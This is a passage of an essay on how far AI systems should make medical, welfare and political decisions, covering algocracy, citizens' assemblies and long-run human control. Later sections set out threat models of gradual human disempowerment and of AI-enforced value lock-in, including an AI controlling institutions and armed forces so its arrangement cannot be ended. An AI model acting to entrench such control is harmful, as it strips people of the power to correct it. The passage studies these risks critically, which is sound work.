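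Giving the doctor the final decision could lead to fewer correct diagnoses than letting the AI decide alone. Among a hundred patients like those in the hard cases, the AI alone would diagnose 83 correctly, and a doctor who ignored it would diagnose 36 correctly. A doctor who sees the AI's answer and then decides will probably fall somewhere in between. The dermatology doctors whom Chanda and colleagues tested corrected about a third of their tool's errors and changed about a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the doctor would correct about 6 of the AI's 17 wrong diagnoses and overturn about 9 of its 83 right ones, leaving 80 correct diagnoses, three fewer than the AI alone. To match the AI while rejecting a tenth of its right answers, the doctor would have to correct about half of its mistakes.

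The actual harm could be much greater, because skin cases are a poor guide to these cases. For at least 47 of every 100 patients, the AI would be right and the doctor's own opinion wrong, so they depend on the doctor being willing to give up that opinion. A doctor too proud to do so could do a great deal of harm, and being able to explain the mistake hardly matters for a patient who dies of a treatable disease.

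It may be too early to apply these numbers to every hospital. Park notes that the physicians were generalists, while specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. It also supplied any finding that was requested, whereas real patients can forget what they have taken or be too embarrassed to mention it. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Still, specialists would have to do far better than the generalists to close the 47-point gap, and many patients never see a specialist.

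The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority strengthens the objection. He argued that if people would act on the right reasons more often by following a directive than by weighing the case themselves, the directive should replace their own weighing. Treating it as one more consideration would bring back the errors it was supposed to prevent. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. That exception plausibly covers choosing whom to marry, but it does not cover deciding whether a patient has lupus.

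Giving doctors the final say on diagnosis is therefore hard to defend where a system outperforms them in this way and continues to do so with real patients. The doctor can still examine the patient, correct the record and notice a missing drug. When the doctor and the system disagree, a hospital could require another test or a specialist's opinion before accepting either view, and tell the patient about both views.

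### Diagnosis and treatment

A correct diagnosis often leaves the hardest choice open. Suppose an 82-year-old has a slow-growing tumour. An operation might give her two more years, but it involves a small risk of death and months of recovery. Two patients with identical scans could reasonably choose differently. The doctor decides which treatments to offer and helps the patient weigh the options, but the patient makes the final decision and may refuse any treatment.

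AI's strengths do not justify giving it diagnosis and leaving treatment to people. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports on a Harvard study in which an OpenAI model excelled at both diagnosing patients and managing their care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends such models for second opinions on both, as an aid to doctors until further trials are done. Still, a test of treatment decisions has to judge them by someone's idea of good care, which the patient may not share. A model could match the experts perfectly and still recommend an operation to a woman who would rather spend the summer in her garden.

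Diagnosis also involves value judgments. MAI-DxO weighs what a test might reveal against its price, so somebody has to decide how much a more certain answer is worth. A biopsy hurts and can cause bleeding, and some patients would rather not know. The better distinction is between finding out what is true and imposing a risk or burden on someone, and hospital staff may move from one to the other several times in a single afternoon. An AI could name the most likely disease and the test that would confirm it, but the patient and her doctor would decide whether to have the test.

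The same distinction applies in the benefits office. The cleaner's case depends on what she earned, but a person should judge the family's case and sign the decision.

### What it costs to reserve a decision

An agency that adopted this frame would start by listing the decisions that only a person may make. Based on the argument about answerability, the list would probably include serious decisions about particular people that depend on a value judgement, such as taking a child into care, detaining a migrant, or stopping a family's income where the law leaves a choice. Courts have begun to set limits of this kind. Huq cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which covers England and Wales, has taken on a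 project to reform the law on public sector automated decision-making. That project would be a good opportunity to draft such a list.

For each decision on the list, the official would write a short first opinion before seeing the AI's. This takes only a few minutes, but people may defend what they have written. On questions of fact where the AI is much better, such as the hard diagnoses, that risk outweighs the benefit, so it makes sense to ask for a first opinion mainly on the judgement of value.

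Written reasons and protected time cost far more. In his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales expects digital government to be capable of huge efficiency savings, and much of the saving comes from cutting the hours officials spend thinking and writing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents and drafts a recommendation, which the referee signs if they agree with it. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation might improve the tool, but it also gives busy referees a reason to agree with the draft.

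If the benefits office spent three hours on each of its four hundred proposed stops a day, it would need 1,200 hours of work a day, or 160 full-time officials. Few governments would pay for that. At five minutes each, four or five officials would be enough, but they would have too little time to weigh each case. If only one case in twenty involves a real choice, eight officials could give each of those cases three hours, while reviewers check the rest for errors. The list of cases that get this much time therefore has to be short. The office also needs a way to identify them, since hardship rarely shows up in payroll data. A cheap way to start would be to send claimants a letter inviting them to describe their circumstances before any money stops.

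Careful decisions also take longer. A claimant whose payments have stopped may prefer a quick and slightly worse ruling to a more thoughtful one later. The office can avoid most of this harm by paying her until the official decides, though it will make some overpayments that it never recovers. Hospitals can't always wait, so in emergencies they would have to let staff act on the AI's advice immediately and explain their actions afterwards. The case for protecting officials' time rests mostly on common sense, so an agency should compare rushed and unrushed decisions on the same files before it pays for eight more officials.

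Even under generous conditions, some matters remain outside the official's control. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the person at the end of the chain judges outputs that earlier choices about objectives and data have already shaped. Santoro imagines a city where an AI system allocates money for roads, power and policing. No single decision is clearly wrong, yet investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Similarly, the official who weighs each family's hardship sees only the families the software has picked out, and cannot change what it looks for. Choices about what the software looks for affect everyone who might claim, and no single official has the standing to make them.

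## Deliberative authority of the public

In a democracy, choices about what a public system looks for belong to the public. In the collective form of deliberative authority, citizens and their representatives hear the arguments and then choose which decisions AI systems may make and which objectives they pursue. For the benefits software, they would decide whether it searches for overpayments or for people who claim too little, how many wrongly stopped payments are tolerable, and whether it may stop anyone's payments in December.

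A legislature can meet this standard, and so can a citizens' assembly with real power. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a citizens' assembly as a group of people, randomly chosen to reflect the wider population, who explore an issue and recommend policies. An opinion poll does not meet the standard, because most people answer without hearing any arguments, and neither does a public hearing held after the minister has signed the contract.

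### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Albania's government has announced that an AI avatar will select all of its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025). The aim is to end corruption and bias. If it works and the best bidder wins every time, would Albanians have any grounds for complaint?

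Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that they might. Algocracy, as Danaher uses the word, is a system in which algorithms structure and limit the part that people play in decisions. It can exist even where an official signs everything. The argument concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to exercise authority over people:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the way they are made.
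2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the results are good.

Danaher modelled this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, replacing the experts with software. If good results make power legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because those in power must be able to justify their decisions with reasons that other people can follow.

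In some Amazon warehouses, software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so a kettle may sit beside a novel. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find the kettle without the software's directions. If each new system in government is a little better but a little harder to follow than the last, people could likewise end up with a government that nobody understands, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

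Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose. They don't need to read the code, but if they know only that tax software picks out likely evaders, they cannot criticise the factors it uses. Danaher gives three reasons why even this middle level of understanding is hard to reach. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret, programmers often can't explain patterns that a system has learned from data, and each program depends on many others. Secrecy is the easiest of these to change, since a government can refuse to buy software that it is not allowed to explain to the public, but Danaher doubts that governments will stand up to the interests involved.

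Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right. Few drivers understand how a city times its traffic lights, and this wrongs nobody, whereas opacity deprives the cleaner of her chance to contest a decision about her rent. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. That may be true of the software, but the agency that uses it still has those duties.

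### Whether good results are enough

Danaher accepts that legitimacy can also come from results. A court that treated everyone with respect but regularly convicted the innocent would not be legitimate, and neither would an accurate court that tortured witnesses. Algorithms might help an understaffed tax agency fund public services, and they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. Danaher therefore weighs the loss of understanding and participation against such gains, and doubts that people should try to dismantle these systems.

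*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, efficiency or public acceptance, when it depends on whether those who control a system are entitled to make the decisions. A neighbour who would manage your savings better than you do still has no right to take over your bank account. Any authority Albania's avatar has over contracts comes from the elected government, which granted it and can take it back. A good record is a reason to grant that authority, but the avatar has none until the government grants it.

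People also need a standard before they can call the results good. If the benefits software finds thirty overpayments for every wrongful stop, voters may disagree about whether it is a success or a scandal, depending on how much worse they consider a wrongful stop than an overpayment. Appealing to results therefore requires choosing an objective first, which is one of the choices this frame reserves for the public.

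### Ministries are opaque too

Ordinary government is also hard to understand. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* points out that human institutions have always been opaque, and that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. In 2010, the psychologists Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer reviewed research on sentencing and found that the reasons judges gave did not reliably show what had influenced them. Voters also know little about most policies and have little incentive to learn, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result.

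This reply shows that many human governments fail to meet the standard in Danaher's first premise, but not that the failure is acceptable. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that we require officials to give reasons because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. States have also built appeals, audits and public inquiries around their officials. The fair comparison is between an official with those safeguards and software with whatever safeguards people have built for it, which may be none. Software does have one advantage, because people can run the counterfactual test on it more thoroughly than on an official.

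The public needs some understanding of such a system to judge it, but Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, finds fault with the two most popular kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed a person's result. The cleaner might learn that she would have kept her money if her second payday had fallen a day later. This is true, but it presents her payday as the problem and doesn't help her judge whether the rule makes sense. When the stakes are high, such explanations can also give the state more power. If parents learn that moving house would lower a risk score that could lead to their child being taken away, they have little choice but to try.

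Pamuk argues that full transparency about the model mostly empowers the specialists who can read such disclosures, many of whom work for the companies that built the systems. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of the students it identified. Americans could not tell from a published list of the phrases that the tool weighs most heavily whether their government should revoke visas over social media posts at all.

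Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system instead. They would have to explain why they set it up to pursue a particular measure, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. They would defend these choices by political standards, such as fairness, which their opponents could dispute. Voters can argue about a ratio of thirty overpayments to each wrongful stop without understanding the model that produced it. This meets much of Danaher's concern if the ratio is correct, but checking it still takes experts.

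### How to divide the work between experts and citizens

Danaher fears that rule by algorithm will become rule by specialists, because citizens and courts need their help to examine complex software. The management scholars Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler try to avoid this by dividing the discussion among three kinds of forum, which they call distributed deliberation.

- Expert forums examine technical questions, such as how reliable a system is and which data it uses. AI companies take an active part.
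- "Mini-publics", small groups of citizens, translate the experts' findings for everyone else and connect them to questions of value. Companies stay out as far as possible.
- The wider public debates what is fair, reports problems that appear once a system is in use, and can resist a system or a policy it rejects.

Outsiders cannot follow everything the experts discuss, so they need other grounds for trusting the conclusions. Buhmann and Fieseler take up a suggestion by the political theorist Alfred Moore. The experts would vote, and those who lost would confirm that the others had heard their objections and given them a fair chance to change the outcome. For the benefits software, a statistician who thought the error rate was too high could put on record that the panel had considered this objection. If the statistician refused, the refusal would warn outsiders.

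Under the model, companies have duties to prevent harm, use AI for socially valuable ends, and help build the institutions that make both possible. Buhmann and Fieseler care most about the third. They hold that complying with existing law is not enough, because even developers cannot fully predict what their systems will do. Companies should explain their systems, listen to the people affected, and keep doing both after launch, when many of the effects first appear.

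It is unclear why companies would do this, since they profit from knowing more than their critics, and a dialogue is cheaper than withdrawing a product. Buhmann and Fieseler acknowledge the danger of "ethics washing", in which a company uses the language of ethics to put off regulation. They answer that such gestures may be an early stage of real commitment, and that firms which cannot explain their systems need public trust. This is more a hope than a safeguard, and a legal duty to disclose would make it more credible. Their idea of a mini-public is also too broad, because it includes think tanks and interest groups, while the model is supposed to keep organised interests out. A random sample of citizens would fit the role better.

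### Forty Swiss residents and a thousand Americans

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the results of such a sample. The centre, part of the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran the exercise in French-speaking Switzerland. According to the centre, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by sex and by age from 16 upwards. The organisers first surveyed 734 residents about their views on AI. Then 40 randomly selected citizens considered how society should govern AI and made 20 proposals, which focus on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The centre offers the report as a "compass" to policymakers and civil society, who are not obliged to follow it.

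Forty people is a small number to represent a region. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, a purely random draw of forty would include nobody from it about 13 per cent of the time. Organisers can prevent this by reserving places for particular groups, but they have to decide which groups matter. The advantage of a small assembly is that its members have a reason to read the briefing papers and learn, because one person in forty can change a recommendation.

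AI companies have run larger and shallower exercises. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The organisers recruited people to resemble the country's adults in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted online on short statements and added more than a thousand of their own. Anthropic turned the statements that had broad support into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's existing ones. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list, and was about as capable. In 2024 the company added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial Claude models.

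The public's input had an effect, but Anthropic decided what to adopt. Participants voted on one another's statements but did not argue with each other, so the process was closer to a survey than to deliberation. They also answered a narrow question, which covered matters such as how a chatbot should treat disabled users but not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model.

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz makes similar criticisms of the public-input projects of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. She says the labs set the agenda, often leave out key questions, and aren't bound by the results. Some projects have taken place only online, used narrow samples, or screened out people who knew nothing about AI, although those people will live with the results too. She considers the experiments useful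 building blocks, but asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever amount to democratic oversight.

### Advice that a sponsor may ignore

A benefits minister might convene forty citizens, chosen by lot, who spend four weekends hearing evidence and debating it. They recommend that nobody's payments stop until an official has spoken to that person. If the minister thanks them but changes nothing, it is questionable whether the public had any authority over the decision.

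The assembly had no authority if the minister would have done the same whatever it recommended. But elected representatives also have authority under this framework. If the minister explains to parliament why the recommendation was refused, and parliament debates the refusal and agrees, the public's representatives have made the decision with knowledge of the assembly's advice. Purely advisory assemblies are therefore easier to defend when a government runs them than when a company does, because no elected body approves a company's decision to ignore its panel.

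Governments have differed in how far they follow citizens' recommendations. In 2020 a convention of 150 French citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three outright, and the government later weakened many others. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the state legalise abortion, parliament called a referendum, and two thirds of voters agreed. An Irish parliamentary committee now wants an assembly on AI. It made this one of the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and repeated it in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

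Reformers want to stop sponsors from controlling the agenda of citizens' assemblies. The Edinburgh report recommends that Britain establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, which would not depend on a minister's willingness to convene it. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot already picks the topics for assemblies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) goes furthest, proposing an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI labs and national governments. It argues that such an assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

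The independence of Landemore's assembly would prevent anyone from keeping a difficult question off its agenda, but it would also mean that nobody had promised to carry out its answers. The benefits minister, by contrast, can change the rule within a day. Governments may also have less reason to listen in future if they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes.

Making an assembly's decisions binding would solve that problem but create another. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to "shortcuts" that take decisions away from citizens in general. She counts binding assemblies among them, because everyone else would have to obey forty people they didn't elect and whose discussions they didn't hear. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* extends her argument to decisions by algorithm, which also bypass public debate and give citizens less of a voice. On this view, letting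 a lottery-selected panel set the benefits rule would take the decision away from citizens in general, as letting the software set it would.

The better remedy is to require the sponsor to respond. Ostbelgien's parliament must discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. A benefits ministry could accept a similar duty with a deadline of, say, three months, followed by a vote in parliament. This would keep the decision with people whom voters can remove, while making it harder for them to ignore the advice quietly. For a company, a contract or law could require it to publish the recommendations in full and answer each one, with a regulator to enforce the duty.

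*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens in an assembly can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but are badly placed to diagnose a technical failure. Diagnosis needs specialists, and the details could be dangerous if they spread. For example, an assembly could decide how many wrongful stops are tolerable, while engineers find out why early paydays cause them.

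### AI as summariser and mediator

Citizens' assemblies are small because people can't hold a conversation with ten thousand others. AI could ease this limit by reading everyone's contributions and drafting a common text. McKinney's *Integrating artificial intelligence into citizens’ assemblies* describes eleven possible uses of AI over the life of an assembly.

The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public reasoning. The system worked with small groups of people in Britain on divisive political questions:

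1. Each person wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system put forward the one likely to have the most support.
4. Members criticised this draft, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, a fairly small lead given that the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Participants' views also moved closer together, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms. The system didn't check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake. Group members also didn't talk to one another, which some people would consider the main purpose of deliberation.

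Governments have since used AI on real disputes. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a contested use of land, more than the city's staff could have handled. California's state programme for online deliberation first used such tools to consult people about rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. But Weinberg finds that current summarising tools tend to understate disagreement and omit uncommon views. They sometimes produce plausible text that doesn't match what people said, and they often adopt the framing of majority-language speakers.

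Whoever builds or configures the summariser therefore gains some control over the agenda. If the benefits ministry invites comments on its software, a tool might file the cleaner's complaint, "the system stopped my money because I was paid early", under "payment issues" with complaints about slow bank transfers, and her point would be lost without anyone censoring it. Weinberg notes that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of this infrastructure. An AI company could therefore end up summarising public opinion about AI companies. Weinberg also notes that public bodies often waive their right to audit the infrastructure or make little use of that right.

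Danaher considered giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to help them keep up with such systems. But citizens would still depend on whoever built the assistants, and Danaher feared that citizens would receive the machines' wisdom instead of taking part themselves.

Weinberg wants independent testers to check that a summarising tool preserves rare and dissenting views at least as well as unaided humans do, and would bar any tool that fails. Weinberg also recommends public investment in open-source tools and wants participants to see how the system has classified their contributions so that they can report mistakes.

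Showing people their own entries is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because random checks easily miss concerns raised by small groups. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise the same unusual concern, an auditor who reads 60 comments at random has about a 30 per cent chance of seeing none of the 200. The auditor would have to read about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If participants check their own entries, 200 people can notice that their concern is missing. The organisers should then have to publish those objections next to the summary, so that decision-makers can read both.

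## Civilisational orientation and the long-run direction of society

When a parliament votes on what its AI systems should aim for, someone has to be able to carry out the decision. Imagine a rich country in 2070 where AI systems run most companies, hospitals and ministries. Trained reviewers check the systems' decisions and almost always find them right. Officials decide the hard cases themselves, a citizens' assembly meets every year, and people live long, comfortable lives. Over twenty years, however, most people come to want a different country, with fewer data centres, more jobs for people, and human teachers in the schools. They elect a government that promises this. The new ministers ask their AI advisers for a plan and learn, correctly, that it would cost two thirds of public revenue, that companies would move their computing abroad, and that nobody remembers how to train a teacher.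 They drop the plan, and so does the next government.

In 2070, people can no longer change where their country is heading, even though no reviewer has missed an error and the public has deliberated as much as it likes. The civilisational orientation frame is about this loss. The counterfactual test for tracking applies here too, and the country fails it because it would not change course within a generation even if most people heard the arguments and came to want something else.

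The frame needs a modest standard, such as being able to stop or reverse a development that people have come to reject. A more ambitious standard would invite the objection that nobody has ever steered a society. No one chose the industrial revolution, for instance. People have met the modest standard before, by abolishing slavery in country after country and, after a 1987 treaty, by phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

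It is harder to say when people have lost this ability. Every government has options it can't afford, and a poor country has not lost control of its future just because it can't fund a space programme. We would say that voters preferred the money if the plan had cost 5 per cent of revenue, and that they had no choice if it had meant starvation. Two thirds is between these cases, and the frame has no cut-off.

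A society's ability to change direction matters even if its people live well. The best reason is that they may be wrong about something, and without that ability they couldn't correct a mistake they discover late. Slave-owning societies, for example, contained many comfortable people who saw nothing to change.

People who want humans to set society's direction also mean two different things by it. Some want humanity to keep the power to choose its direction, whatever it chooses. Others believe that a religious, philosophical or national tradition already offers some knowledge of where society should go, and want AI to serve those ends. If a country voted, after a free and thorough debate, to let machines decide whom to kill in its wars, its people would still be setting its direction, but followers of many traditions would consider the decision gravely wrong.

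### How people could lose influence without a revolt

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen without any AI system seizing power, through six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
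2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
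6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

People exercise explicit control when they vote out a government, strike, or boycott a company. Implicit control is easier to overlook because no one has ever lived without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies therefore have to please their customers and staff, even if nobody in the company cares about human welfare.

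States depend on people in the same way. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 per cent of a state's revenue. If half the workers join a general strike, the state loses 30 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts, and ministers have a strong reason to negotiate. Years later, taxes on the profits of AI companies supply most of the revenue, and taxes on wages only 10 per cent. The same strike now costs the state 5 per cent of its revenue. Everybody still has a vote, but ministers have much less to fear from ignoring people between elections, and less reason to pay for their schools.

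Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would make up for lost wages but create a political problem. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for income, which would give it economic leverage over them. The researchers also doubt that better AI models would be enough. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole moved away from human needs, much as every minister's adviser in 2070 gave honest and accurate advice.

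### What oil states suggest

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about states with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens. The evidence for this is mixed. Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data going back to the nineteenth century, and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began around 1980, after governments had taken over oil profits that used to go to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money, and it is still an open question who will collect the profits from AI.

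Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. That is encouraging for countries that build strong institutions before AI income arrives. But oil can only pay for a police force or a tax office, and Norway still needs its citizens to work in them. A state with capable AI might not need people for that work.

Pensioners are a better counterexample to the claim that influence depends on being needed. Most no longer work and few could fight, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Explicit control through voting seems able to protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners may also be protected because they have children who work and because the officials who pay pensions expect to be old one day. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect a whole population whose labour was not needed.

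### Whether institutions serve people now

The first of the six claims, that institutions mostly produce what people want, is the easiest to attack. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When they controlled for what rich Americans and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on government policy. Critics later pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of these questions, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of the 185 where they disagreed. Ordinary people often got what they wanted, though perhaps mainly because richer people wanted it too.

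Kulveit and colleagues assume only that people have some influence they could lose, not that present institutions are just or always satisfy people. But if the wealthy already have most of the influence, as the American findings suggest, the loss might look different. AI might at first leave the wealthy in charge and make everyone else easier to ignore, so that a few humans would rule rather than machines.

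Recovery is also harder from a weaker starting position. The share of American adults in the lowest band of an international literacy test rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Someone who struggles with a long text will find it hard to tell whether an AI-drafted law serves them. Schools and governments had this problem before they relied on AI, so limiting AI alone would not solve it.

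### Whether people would respond in time

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice this change and still fail to stop it, because each system they could use to resist is also under pressure. If voters want the state to protect jobs, companies that profit from AI can spend part of those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A country that holds back on AI may also fall behind others that don't.

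A more hopeful reply is that people will have AI advisers who can warn them. If those advisers are honest, a population could understand its situation better than any before it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But advice does not by itself give people the power to change course, and the ministers of 2070 lacked that power even though they understood their situation well.

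Their claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible is the least certain, because people have regained political influence after long periods without it. Portugal was a dictatorship for 48 years. In April 1974, rebel soldiers entered Lisbon, and an officer loyal to the regime ordered his men to fire on them. The men refused, and the regime fell the same day.

That example gives some comfort, but it also shows that recovery can depend on people refusing to fire. Autonomous weapons would have fired unless somebody had designed them not to. Some kinds of automation therefore seem more likely than others to lead to permanent disempowerment. A country that has automated its shops and accounting can probably reverse this with some difficulty, but one that has automated its army and police may have removed the people who could have made a reversal possible. Critics who doubt that disempowerment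 would be irreversible have a strong case about the economy but a weak one about the security forces.

### Value lock-in

People could also lose the power to steer society because someone deliberately fixes its direction. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term value lock-in for an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. Past rulers who wanted this eventually died, their successors had different aims, and officials reinterpreted their orders.

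Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A ruler could train a system on a detailed description of the chosen values and store many identical copies. Software does not age, and comparing the copies could reveal any changes. The system could then run the institutions that enforce the values and answer new questions as the ruler would have. If it also controlled the world's armed forces, no outside rival could end the arrangement.

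The last step requires far more power than any government has now, so this danger is remote compared with that of a badly designed benefits system. But a well-meaning generation, and not only a tyrant, could lock in its values, including the mistaken ones. A European government of 1850 with such a system might have permanently preserved its views on women and colonies.

Some lock-in seems desirable, however. Germany's constitution bars parliament from amending away its protection of human dignity or the basic democratic order, however large the majority. People may have to fix some rules permanently to keep everything else open, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. A sensible test of a fixed rule is whether it leaves people more able to change their minds about other things, as the German clause does and a state religion would not.

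### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another philosopher, proposed a way to avoid deciding too soon. Humanity would first reach a state of low risk from catastrophes of every kind. It would then enter a period Ord calls the long reflection, and spend a long time working out what kind of future is best before taking irreversible steps, such as redesigning human nature or settling other star systems. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime.

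The argument is attractive if three things are true:

1. Our present values are probably wrong in ways we can't yet see.
2. More time and discussion would tend to improve them.
3. Waiting costs little compared with a permanent mistake.

The second of these is the doubtful one. People have discussed ethics for more than two thousand years, and on some matters, such as slavery, opinion has changed a great deal and not changed back. On others, such as what we owe to people who don't exist yet, philosophers disagree as much as ever. A period of reflection might never end unless it had a deadline, which would make it another rushed decision.

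The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to the proposal in 2021. He argued that large irreversible changes usually come from millions of small choices that each look harmless, such as where people live and how many children they have. Preventing such changes for centuries would require watching and restraining far more than a few dangerous technologies, and that would amount to a world government. Such a government might not give up its power when the reflection was over. This is a serious problem because the institution meant to protect the choice could itself cause lock-in.

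MacAskill's alternative is less demanding because it needs no world government or starting date. He wants a "morally exploratory world", with many different societies, free speech, and freedom to move between them, so that better ideas have a chance to prevail. But ideas can also spread because people find them flattering or because their supporters have larger armies. Free movement helps with this problem only if other countries let people in, which they often don't at present.

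### A pope's answer

Those proposals leave open what ends technology should serve, but Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that it must serve humanity instead of concentrating power or weakening human dignity (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*). Leo issued the encyclical, a formal letter on moral and social teaching, in May 2026. He presented it at the Vatican beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who acknowledged that companies like Anthropic need moral guidance.

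The encyclical mainly criticises the "technocratic paradigm", a term Pope Francis made prominent in a 2015 letter on the environment. The term means a habit of treating the world, including people, as material to control, and of judging every question by efficiency. Someone with this habit asks how to care for old people at the lowest cost and hardly notices that they have stopped asking what old people are owed. AI can strengthen the habit because it is so good at reaching whatever target its users can measure.

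Leo argues that human conscience must guide technology and set its limits. In Catholic thought, conscience is a judgement about what is truly right, so it can be mistaken, and a majority vote can't settle what is right. Leo applies this most firmly in the encyclical to killing, where he holds that people may not entrust irreversible lethal decisions to AI. Unlike most rules governments have discussed for autonomous weapons, this prohibition does not depend on how accurate the machine is.

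This approach has an advantage over proposals that only keep options open. Someone who cares only about a society's power to steer has no objection if it freely chooses a terrible destination, as long as it can turn back. The encyclical can say now that some destinations are wrong, without waiting for a long reflection to finish.

Catholic social teaching has to explain why anyone outside the Church should accept its ends. It usually appeals to reasons meant to be recognisable to everybody, and many atheists would agree that a machine should not choose whom to kill. Agreement is weaker on other questions that AI will raise, such as embryo design or assisted dying. The Church has also revised its own teaching. It accepted capital punishment for centuries, and Pope Francis changed the catechism to call the practice inadmissible only in 2018. If a pope in 1950 had been able to fix the Church's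 moral judgement in software, that change might never have happened. So even people who want a tradition to supply the ends have a reason to keep the power to revise them.

### Who speaks for a civilisation

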